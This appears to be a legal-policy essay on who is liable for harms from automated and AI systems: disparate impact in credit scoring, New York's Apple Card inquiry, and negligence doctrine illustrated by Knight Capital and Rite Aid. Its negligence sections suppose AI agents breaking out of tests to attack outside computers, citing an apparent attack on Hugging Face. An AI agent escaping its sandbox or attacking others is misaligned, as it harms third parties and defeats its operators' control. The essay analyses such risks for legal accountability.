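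### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Developers can often train many models that predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Two such models make about the same number of mistakes but about different people, so one may reject far more women than the other.

Another invented example has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 700 in each group would repay a loan. Model A relies heavily on credit history, while Model B gives more weight to income and rent payments.

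| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 750 | 675 |
| Women approved | 550 | 625 |
| Ratio of women's rate to men's | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Good borrowers rejected | 250 | 250 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 150 | 150 |
| Correct decisions out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If the loans are of equal size, the lender should be indifferent between the models, because each results in 1,300 loans and 150 defaults. But model A fails the four-fifths test and model B passes it comfortably.

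Searching for a less discriminatory alternative is much more practical for a lender using a model than it was for Duke Power, which would have had to devise and try out a new test. The lender can retrain the model with different settings and compare the results on past applications. An applicant usually has neither the model nor the data, so much depends on whether she can get them through the lawsuit or whether the lender has a duty to search for alternatives itself.

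Real alternatives are rarely as clear-cut as model B. One might halve the disparity but add three defaults per thousand loans. In a comparable employment case, the Office of Legal Counsel would let the employer win, because it requires an alternative to be equally effective, counting "the cost or other burdens". A looser standard would need to specify how much profit a company must give up for a given gain in equality, and the 1991 Act gives no figure.

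### The case for liability by result

A woman whom model A rejects loses the same loan whether the lender wanted to exclude her or never noticed that it was doing so. She sees only her own rejection, while the lender has the records that would show the pattern. The lender also chose the model and earns money from it. It can find and fix the problem much more easily than she can, and liability gives it a reason to look. A rule that requires intent would reward a lender for never comparing its results by sex, much as New York's old rule on dog bites gave owners little reason to learn about their animals.

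Intent is also especially hard to prove when software makes the decision. A loan officer who distrusts women may reveal it in an email, but a model trained to predict defaults has no opinion of women, and its developers may not have thought about them at all. If only intent counts, a lender could legally keep using model A indefinitely, even with model B available at no cost.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which fourteen state attorneys general issued in September 2026, also argues that examining results can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination and prejudice that people do not recognize in themselves. Even those who think that only intentional discrimination is wrong might therefore accept some false alarms in order to catch people who hide their motives.

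Advocates also say that lenders still deny mortgages to nonwhite applicants at higher rates than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center). This comparison is better evidence than a raw gap because it accounts for some innocent explanations. But it does not identify which lender's practice is responsible, so it would not get a plaintiff past the first step.

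### The case against it

Critics first point to the text of Title VII, which forbids discrimination "because of" race or sex. An employer that gives everyone the same test has not obviously rejected anyone because of either. Congress largely answered this objection for employment in the 1991 Act, and the Court answered it for housing in 2015, relying partly on wording in the Fair Housing Act that refers to the effects of an action. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait, but it has no equivalent of the 1991 amendment.

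The best reply for lending is that federal regulations stated from 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* points out. Agencies kept that reading for almost 50 years. But judges now give less weight to legislative history than they did in the 1970s, and the textual objection is much stronger for credit than for jobs.

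Another objection is that the doctrine pushes companies toward the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did best. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers face this pressure constantly.

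The two credit models show why this objection is serious. Replacing model A with model B costs the lender nothing, but it approves 75 fewer men, including some who would have repaid. Those men could complain that the lender picked the model because of its effect on their sex. The Office of Legal Counsel says that an employer intentionally discriminates if it takes even a neutral step to alter the racial balance. A lender that accepted this reasoning might fear a lawsuit whichever model it chose.

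*Ricci* provides a good answer, though courts have yet to settle how far it extends to software. The Court allowed employers to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone has taken it. The firefighters in that case had studied for a particular exam and earned their scores. Loan applicants have no similar claim to be judged by a particular model, especially if the lender compares candidate models before using any of them. Adjusting individual scores by sex afterwards would be much harder to defend.

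Critics also say that companies are held responsible for disparities they did not cause. The bank in the earlier example did not cause fewer women to have long credit histories. Older discrimination may have done that, or the way couples arrange their finances. The requirement to identify a specific practice is meant to deal with this by making the bank answer only for how it uses the histories. But the effect of that use is hard to separate from the effect of the difference in the histories themselves. If a court treats the difference as the cause, almost no accurate scoring model could have an unlawful impact. If it treats any use of the histories as the cause, the bank has to justify every use of a fact that is unevenly distributed between groups.

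The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve these problems by making each of the three steps harder for plaintiffs. The most striking change is to the second step, where an employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. That is a surprisingly weak definition of "necessity". The Office fairly complains that the existing Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of study showing that a test predicts job performance, but the paperwork could be reduced without lowering the standard.

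Another weakness is that the opinion relies on *Wards Cove* for the rule that alternatives must be equally effective. The 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The Office of Legal Counsel can still cite similar language from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined it.

More importantly, disparate impact would become a way of detecting probable intent. A company that refused an equally good and less discriminatory model might still lose because its refusal would look suspicious, while a company that had never searched for one would look merely careless. The doctrine would then lose most of its usefulness for AI systems, since nobody intended the disparity.

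### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It directs federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the importance of each agency's response depends on where the liability came from.

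In lending, much of the legal basis for disparate-impact liability came from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removes the regulation's effects test and declares that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The agency reasons in part that the Supreme Court has not recognized such claims under every antidiscrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains.

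Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. On May 27, the National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies sued in federal court in Washington, D.C. They allege that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The plaintiffs must first show that the rule directly interferes with their own core activities, a common obstacle for organizations, according to Mayer Brown (2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit, in Massachusetts. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

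Rejected applicants can also ask a judge to interpret the Act independently. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so neither the CFPB's new reading nor its old one binds them. But even a judge who disagrees with the CFPB may be unable to help someone who is refused credit before the court rules, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes that rule down.

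The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulations, but apparently has not yet made the repeal final. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that a final repeal would leave courts to decide these cases without HUD's framework. Courts would still have to follow *Inclusive Communities*. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans as well as homes, so mortgage applicants keep a federal claim that people seeking credit cards or student loans may have lost.

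In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that applies to recipients of federal money. This repeal probably has a greater practical effect than HUD's would, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce such rules under Title VI. When an agency withdraws them, victims cannot bring the case themselves.

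The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on employment on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. The EEOC then planned to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the framework for showing that a test is job-related. By October, it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule seems to have appeared yet. Title VII itself has not changed, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that workers can still sue under it.

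The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also abandoned disparate impact on August 7. It said that alleging unintentional discrimination exceeds its authority and in effect makes companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

All this leaves private plaintiffs with much less help, even where the statute still supports their claim. An agency can demand a lender's records before it files a case, while an applicant usually has to file first and hope the case survives long enough to obtain them. Losing the agency's help is therefore serious when the scoring model is hidden.

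### What the states can still do

State attorneys general have similar investigative powers and their own laws to enforce. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The company agreed to test them and set up a system for overseeing them.

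The college default rate is an example of a correlated input. It contains no information about race, but students of different races attend different colleges in different proportions. A lender that uses it also judges applicants partly by what other students did. Earnest might have argued that the rate predicts repayment, and the attorney general might have replied that the applicant's own finances predict it just as well. The parties settled, so no court weighed those arguments, and the case is more useful as a guide to what a state will investigate than as a precedent.

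New Jersey has gone further and adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is essentially the dilemma between model A and model B. The argument could weaken state enforcement more than anything the CFPB has done, because the CFPB's rule concerns one federal statute, while the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds states too. If the Supreme Court decided that liability for unequal results violates that guarantee, states could not restore such liability by passing new laws.

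### Patterns and single acts

Disparate impact works best when a company applies the same method to many people. Credit scoring and hiring software produce thousands of comparable decisions, so investigators can calculate rates, look for a cause and test a replacement on the same cases. It also reveals harm that isn't visible in any single decision, because decisions that each have a reasonable explanation can still add up to an unjustified disparity.

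A court would have almost nothing to compare in the attack on Hugging Face. One company was the victim, and nobody has suggested that the agents selected it because of anyone's race or sex. Repeating the test thousands of times would show how often agents break out, which would be valuable evidence of danger but not of disparate impact. The doctrine concerns how harm is divided between groups, so an agent that attacked every group's computers at the same rate would pass the four-fifths test.

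An AI agent could still come under the doctrine if a company used it for repeated decisions, such as screening tenants, and the agent developed an unplanned screening method that produced unequal results. The company could not defend the disparity by showing that it hadn't expected the method. The victim of a single break-in needs some other basis for liability, such as a failure to take reasonable care.

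## New York's investigation of the Apple Card

The Apple Card inquiry shows how a regulator looks for disparate impact when software makes the decisions. On November 7, 2019, less than three months after the card's launch, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple lived in a community property state, where spouses generally jointly own what either earns. In *About the Apple Card* (2019), his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote that she had never made a late payment and had a higher credit score than he did. Apple Card representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" when she asked for a reason.

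Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, then reported that his limit was ten times his wife's. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied the Twitter response as one of four cases in which users tested an algorithm themselves. They concluded that sharing and outrage seem especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities. New York opened its investigation within days. However, people who answer an angry post are not a representative sample. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits*, describe an opposite case, in which Wieczner had a limit of $20,000 and her husband, whose credit score was almost identical, got $7,500.

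Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called this a weak defense based on "fairness through unawareness". Linda Lacewell, who headed the New York State Department of Financial Services, rejected the defense that an algorithm had scored each applicant individually. She said the state's discrimination law also covers algorithms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the 'sexism' of its new Apple Card* (2019).

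### What the regulator examined

The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and Goldman Sachs, met their representatives and interviewed applicants who had complained. On the question of deliberate discrimination, it found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman Sachs intentionally judged women and men by different standards.

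The Department's examiners looked for disparate impact by applying regression analysis, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. They used Goldman Sachs's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the card's launch until the first complaints. In March 2021 the Department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that it had found no disparate-impact violation.

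The Department asked Goldman Sachs about each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank cited factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and the Department found nothing unlawful among them. In couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores. One might have several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

Many couples share a credit card by making one spouse an "authorized user", who can spend on the account without a credit check. The Apple Card did not allow this, so each spouse had to apply separately. A woman who had used her husband's cards for years might only then discover how little credit history she had of her own.

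This explanation fits many of the complaints but may not fit the first one. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said her credit score was higher than her husband's, and the Department did not publish the factors behind her limit. Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed the couple's files again and raised her limit to match his. The first decision may have been a mistake, or the bank may have made an exception for a customer with a large audience. She suspected the latter and wrote that "rich people nearly always get their way".

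### What "equivalent credit characteristics" leaves out

The earlier invented example, in which a model approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, shows what such a comparison can miss. A regression on those applicants would estimate this formula:

approval rate = 30% + 50 points for a long history + *b* points for being a woman

Here *b*, the coefficient for sex, is zero because the model treats men and women with the same credit history alike. If the analyst leaves credit history out of the formula, *b* becomes −15 percentage points, the gap between men's 65% approval rate and women's 50%. Both figures are correct, because the first measures whether similar files get similar treatment and the second measures how much less often women get credit.

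A regulator can reasonably make the first comparison, since lenders may lawfully offer different terms to people whose creditworthiness differs. But a short credit history may mean different things for different people. A wife who has paid the household's bills on time for 20 years may have a short history because the accounts were in her husband's name. The regression compares her with a man whose history is equally short, even if he has much less experience managing money.

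*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem included-variable bias and illustrates it with *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. An analyst who looked only at applicants with diplomas would miss much of the gap in hiring between Black and white applicants, because the diploma rule was what kept Black applicants out. Leaving out relevant factors can also mislead by making a lawful difference look like discrimination.

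Their solution is to estimate each person's risk from all the available information, and then to control for that risk alone. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops in New York City. Among people with a similar estimated chance of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The disparities were substantially larger than in a standard regression that controlled for everything the police had recorded.

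The strength of the Apple Card finding of no difference between men and women depends on which characteristics the examiners controlled for. If they controlled for only a few basic facts, such as income and debt, the finding is informative, because some other input to the model could have put women at a disadvantage and evidently did not. If they controlled for everything the model used, they were almost certain to find no difference. The Department did not list its controls or publish any coefficients. It also did not report separate results for approvals and credit limits, although the original complaint was about a limit.

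The Department did not explain how it determined applicants' sex, which the bank said it did not know. If the examiners inferred sex from first names, as analysts often do, wrong guesses would have mixed the two groups and made any real difference between them look smaller.

The Department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate old discrimination. One of its examples is payday lending. Payday lenders typically do not report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports, so someone who relies on these loans can damage her credit record but not improve it.

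A fuller inquiry into disparate impact would have examined whether another model could predict repayment as well with less effect on women. The Department mentions no search for such a model, but it describes an experiment with different data. For some months, Goldman Sachs let some applicants with little or no credit history share their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file. Approved applicants could get a credit limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the program after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

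### Testing a model against repayment

Lending software that doesn't use applicants' sex may still misjudge women's risk. Comparing the profits on loans to women and to men is a way to check for this bias, which controls would hide. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for about 80,000 personal loans from another US lender, whose software approved and priced loans without using sex or race.

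If a lender prices every loan according to its real risk, loans to women and men should be about equally profitable. In this case, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying too much for the risk they posed. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that doesn't explain the gap, because it rated men as riskier and so should have earned slightly more on their loans.

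The lender would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model slightly overestimated women's risk of default. The lender's records were also evidence of an overestimate, because women defaulted less often than men paying the same interest rate.

Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected its errors and would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points, but US lenders may not legally use either trait. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) had described the same dilemma when the Apple Card story broke. The correction would also have cut Black borrowers' approval rate by three points, because the rebuilt model had underestimated the risk of lending to them.

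None of this shows whether Goldman Sachs's model predicted women's repayment accurately. New York could have checked, because by March 2021 people who got the card in its first months had been using it for more than a year, and the bank knew who had paid. The Department does not say that it compared women's and men's repayments.

### Women's and men's credit limits nationally

Independent evidence suggests that differences in card limits between men and women are usually small. *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, linked mortgage applications to credit records for about one million people. Between 2006 and 2017, men's combined card limits averaged $1,312 more than those of women with similar incomes, credit scores and other characteristics, a gap of about 4.5% of the men's average.

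Most of the gap came from people with very high limits. At the 80th percentile, men's limits were at least $2,000 higher, while at the median and below, women's were about $100 to $300 higher. A limit 20 times larger is far outside this pattern, even for a wealthy couple.

Blascak and Tranfaglia also split the average gap into parts. They attributed only 10% of it to differences between men and women in the characteristics they could observe, and another 87% to the same characteristics going with different limits for men and women. The 87% may reflect discrimination, but it also includes the effect of anything missing from the data, such as current income and employment. In counties that had suffered mass layoffs, in which more men than women usually lose their jobs, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant $278. Customers' choices matter too, because people who ask for more credit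 tend to end up with higher total limits.

Blascak and Tranfaglia think unequal treatment by lenders is an unlikely cause, because card decisions are now highly automated. Automation reduces a prejudiced loan officer's influence, but it doesn't rule out disparate impact.

The study also excludes many of the people most relevant to the Apple Card complaints. It covers only people who took out a mortgage alone, so a wife whose husband was the only one named on their mortgage would not appear in it. Because it adds up the limits on all of a person's cards, it could also miss a larger gap in the starting limits on one card.

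### A rushed launch and poor explanations

The New York State Department of Financial Services faulted Apple and Goldman Sachs for their customer service and lack of transparency. Federal law requires lenders to explain why they refused credit, but not why they set a particular limit, so Jamie Heinemeier Hansson had no right under that law to the explanation she wanted. Goldman Sachs also made new customers wait six months before they could appeal their limits. The Department concluded that the bank seemed unprepared for surprising results from its model, and that internal deadlines and pressure to launch on schedule had made matters worse.

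Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints. The Apple Card website began explaining what data the bank considered, and in June 2020 the companies introduced a program that gives some rejected applicants steps for improving their credit. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. These changes made decisions easier to understand and sometimes easier to reverse, but the Department reported no change to the scoring model.

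### Apple's card, Goldman Sachs's decisions

Customers had good reason to blame Apple for their credit limits, because Apple (2019) had announced the card as its own creation. But the Department's fair-lending review was about Goldman Sachs, which had set the credit policy. The advertising still affects how people remember the case. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists Apple as the target of the investigation and does not mention Goldman Sachs in that entry.

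On October 23, 2024, the CFPB held both Apple and Goldman Sachs responsible for their parts in the card and ordered them to pay more than $89 million in total. Goldman Sachs owed at least $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and Apple owed a $25 million penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024). The orders concerned the handling of disputed charges and misleading statements about interest-free installments, not the scoring model.

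Under the companies' contract, customers could dispute a charge through Apple's software, and Goldman Sachs would investigate. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman Sachs, the bank was late in sending, or never sent, about 157,000 notices acknowledging a dispute and about 145,000 letters announcing its decision.

Apple's failure came from the design of a form. In June 2020, it began asking some customers who had reported a problem to fill out a second form with more information. Tens of thousands never completed it, and Apple did not forward their disputes to the bank, so neither company investigated them, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple. The CFPB classed Apple as a "service provider" to the bank and found its conduct unfair because it caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that had no offsetting benefit.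 The CFPB did not need to show that anyone at Apple wanted the disputes to go uninvestigated.

The orders also help explain the rush that New York had criticized. Apple could seek $25 million from Goldman Sachs for every 90 days the bank delayed the launch. A presentation to the bank's board on August 16, 2019, described the disputes system as "not fully ready" but also reported "no significant impediments to launch". The card came out four days later. Chopra said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* that the bank had made a business decision to go ahead.

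Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Apple said it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's account of its conduct. The CFPB terminated the order against Apple on September 22, 2025, and waived any alleged failure to comply with it, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc* page. Apple had already paid the penalty.

### The report's weight in later cases

New York's report does not bind any court. It is an agency's account of its own investigation, and no judge examined the data or heard an opposing expert. A lender accused of bias could cite the report to show that a regulator accepted a regression with controls as an answer to a charge of disparate impact. A court could still demand the details the Department left out, and might reach a different conclusion about this model or another.

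Applicants can use the report too. After finding no evidence of intentional discrimination, the Department still examined the model's results. It also expected the bank to explain individual decisions, which could be difficult for a lender whose model is harder to interpret.

The Department relied on both federal and New York law. Unless a court overturns the CFPB's 2026 rule, a similar inquiry into a credit card would probably have to base any finding of disparate impact on New York's Human Rights Law.

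## The view that companies owe reasonable care

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it treats every group alike. It can be liable for a single accident as well as for a pattern of decisions. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful injuries even if they have no contract with whoever injured them. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

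### The four elements

A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm that the law compensates.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish for physical injuries. Ayres and Balkin quote the standard American summary of tort law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. According to a Lawfare article about frontier AI developers, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Someone who never bought or used a developer's product can therefore still sue the developer.

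The duty is much narrower if the victim loses only money or suffers only distress. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer may have no negligence claim, since the law imposes a duty to prevent purely financial loss only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cover AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This could matter to Hugging Face if a court treated the cost of recovering from a break-in as financial loss rather than property damage.

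Whether a company breached its duty of care depends on what it did, regardless of what its staff intended. The breach, and not just the AI system, must also have caused the harm. If a bank never tested its credit model, but a proper test would have found nothing wrong, the failure to test did not cause anyone's loss.

### "Risky agents without intentions"

Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to a legal agent, a person or company that acts on behalf of another. The program also acts for someone and can hurt others while doing so, but it has no intentions. They therefore propose objective standards for everyone who designs the program, uses it or offers it to others. These standards would also cover the choice to use AI at all.

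Under this approach, a company can't lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software. If the law expects a financial adviser to take the highest care of a client's interests, it should expect the same of a firm that gives the job to an AI program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore keep a stricter standard than negligence wherever the law already applies one to people.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents crimes when a user asks what someone has done. A court would learn nothing by asking whether the model acted with malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story before publishing it. They would ask whether the designers chose the training material carefully, built filters, tested for false accusations and updated the system as problems appeared. A user who publishes the accusation has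 a separate duty to check it, although that duty could shrink if models become reliable enough.

Judging whether a company took reasonable care means examining decisions that people made and often recorded, rather than a program's mind, which would be hopeless to examine. But the standard leaves open how much testing is enough.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

American lawyers often answer that question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of that precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

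*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a company plans to test an AI agent on a computer with broad network access. There is a 2% chance that the agent will break into an outsider's computers and do $20 million of damage, so the expected harm is $400,000. For $200,000, the company could block every connection except those on an approved list, which would prevent nine out of ten such break-ins. The list would reduce the expected harm by $360,000, so the company is negligent if it runs the test without one.

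With the list in place, the chance of a break-in is 0.2% and the expected harm is $40,000. The company could remove that risk by paying engineers $500,000 to approve each connection by hand, but the formula does not require this because the cost exceeds the expected harm. If a break-in happens anyway, the victim bears the $20 million loss, whereas under strict liability the company would pay for it.

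The burden of a precaution includes benefits that other people lose. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Refusing may prevent some overdoses, but it also withholds useful information from everyone else who asks. Under negligence law, a court can count that loss even if the developer earns nothing from those answers.

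Juries rarely do such arithmetic. They hear that the company could have restricted the agent's access, and they decide whether a reasonable company would have done so. The formula still helps show which facts the answer depends on.

### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI agent will break out of a test, but the company can work out how high that chance must be to justify the approved list. The list costs $200,000 and would prevent 90% of a possible $20 million loss, so it is worth paying for if the chance is above about 1.1%.

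| Chance of a break-in | Expected harm the list prevents | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $18,000 | No |
| 1% | $180,000 | No |
| 2% | $360,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $1,800,000 | Yes |

Suppose half the company's experts think the chance is 0.1% and half think it is 10%. If the company gives both groups equal weight, the average is about 5%, and the list prevents roughly $900,000 of expected harm. Under the formula, the company must then buy the list, even though half the experts consider it a waste of money. The size of the possible loss matters just as much. If a break-in could cost $1 billion, the list would be worth buying even if the chance were about one in 4,500.

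A clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each test had a 3% chance of a break-in, the company would still have almost a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 tests. It would need about 270 clean tests to be 95% confident that the chance per test was below 1.1%. Those tests would also have to involve agents as capable as the new one.

Research can be a reasonable precaution. A study that established which half of the experts was right would be worth about $91,000 to the company and its potential victims together, because there is an even chance that the company could safely do without the list. A company that refused to pay $30,000 for such a study could hardly excuse itself by saying it did not know the risk.

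In practice, liability may discourage such research. Ramakrishnan warns that AI developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers. If a company ignores a study, a plaintiff can easily use it as evidence. Courts can also treat willful ignorance as unreasonable, but a plaintiff may never learn that the company chose not to do a study.

### Knight Capital's missing controls

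Regulators have penalized companies for poor safeguards around automated systems without alleging that anyone wanted the harm. Knight Capital was a brokerage firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed stocks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the firm's 2012 trading disaster to a mistake in installing software.

Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and did not retest the rest. In July 2012, it began installing new software that reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

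When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Its trades also moved share prices, so some other investors paid more or received less.

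The SEC's market access rule required Knight to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC called the violations willful, but explained in a footnote that this meant only that Knight knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

The Knight case is an imperfect precedent for AI agents, because Knight's software did not learn and investigators could trace every step of the failure. But some of the missing controls would have been useful whatever the cause, and Knight could have seen their value without foreseeing the forgotten code. It could have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in, or stopped trading automatically when its total exposure passed a limit.

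The SEC also said that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the disaster. If a second technician's time had cost $500, a chance of about one in 920,000 of preventing Knight's own loss would have been enough to justify the check. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a web engineer's response, objects to treating the SEC's order as a post-mortem of the accident. After any failure, it is easy to name a check that would have caught it, but beforehand a company has thousands of possible checks to choose from.

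This objection is more convincing about the double-check than about the rest of the case. Knight had received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, although it had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had responded by fixing that particular system. A reasonable company would have checked whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

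Knight's loss also suggests that financial incentives alone may not make companies careful. The firm stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money and still did not take cheap precautions.

### Rite Aid's false matches

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a similar case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged that the system compared customers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent alerts to employees' phones. Most watchlist entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

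The complaint describes thousands of false matches. Over five days, the system generated more than 900 alerts for one person on the list, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. In another incident, employees called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to an image they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable harm, not that it wanted to accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and one vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

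In the settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC also required the company to stop using any similar biometric system whose risks to consumers it could not control. The complaint alleged that the errors fell more heavily on women and people of color, but it rested mainly on the company's lack of testing and oversight. The FTC could therefore probably bring much of the same case today, even though it abandoned disparate impact in August 2026.

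Neither case produced a court ruling on negligence. Both companies settled with regulators, who did not have to prove an individual victim's injury as a private plaintiff would. The SEC also had a rule requiring controls in advance. The cases are better evidence of what regulators consider reasonable than of what a victim could win.

### Following industry custom

A common criticism of negligence is that it protects companies that do what everyone else does. An essay in Noema argues that AI developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury. According to the essay, if OpenAI had done the standard training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model, it would probably not be liable when someone bypassed the safeguards to run an internet scam, even if engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

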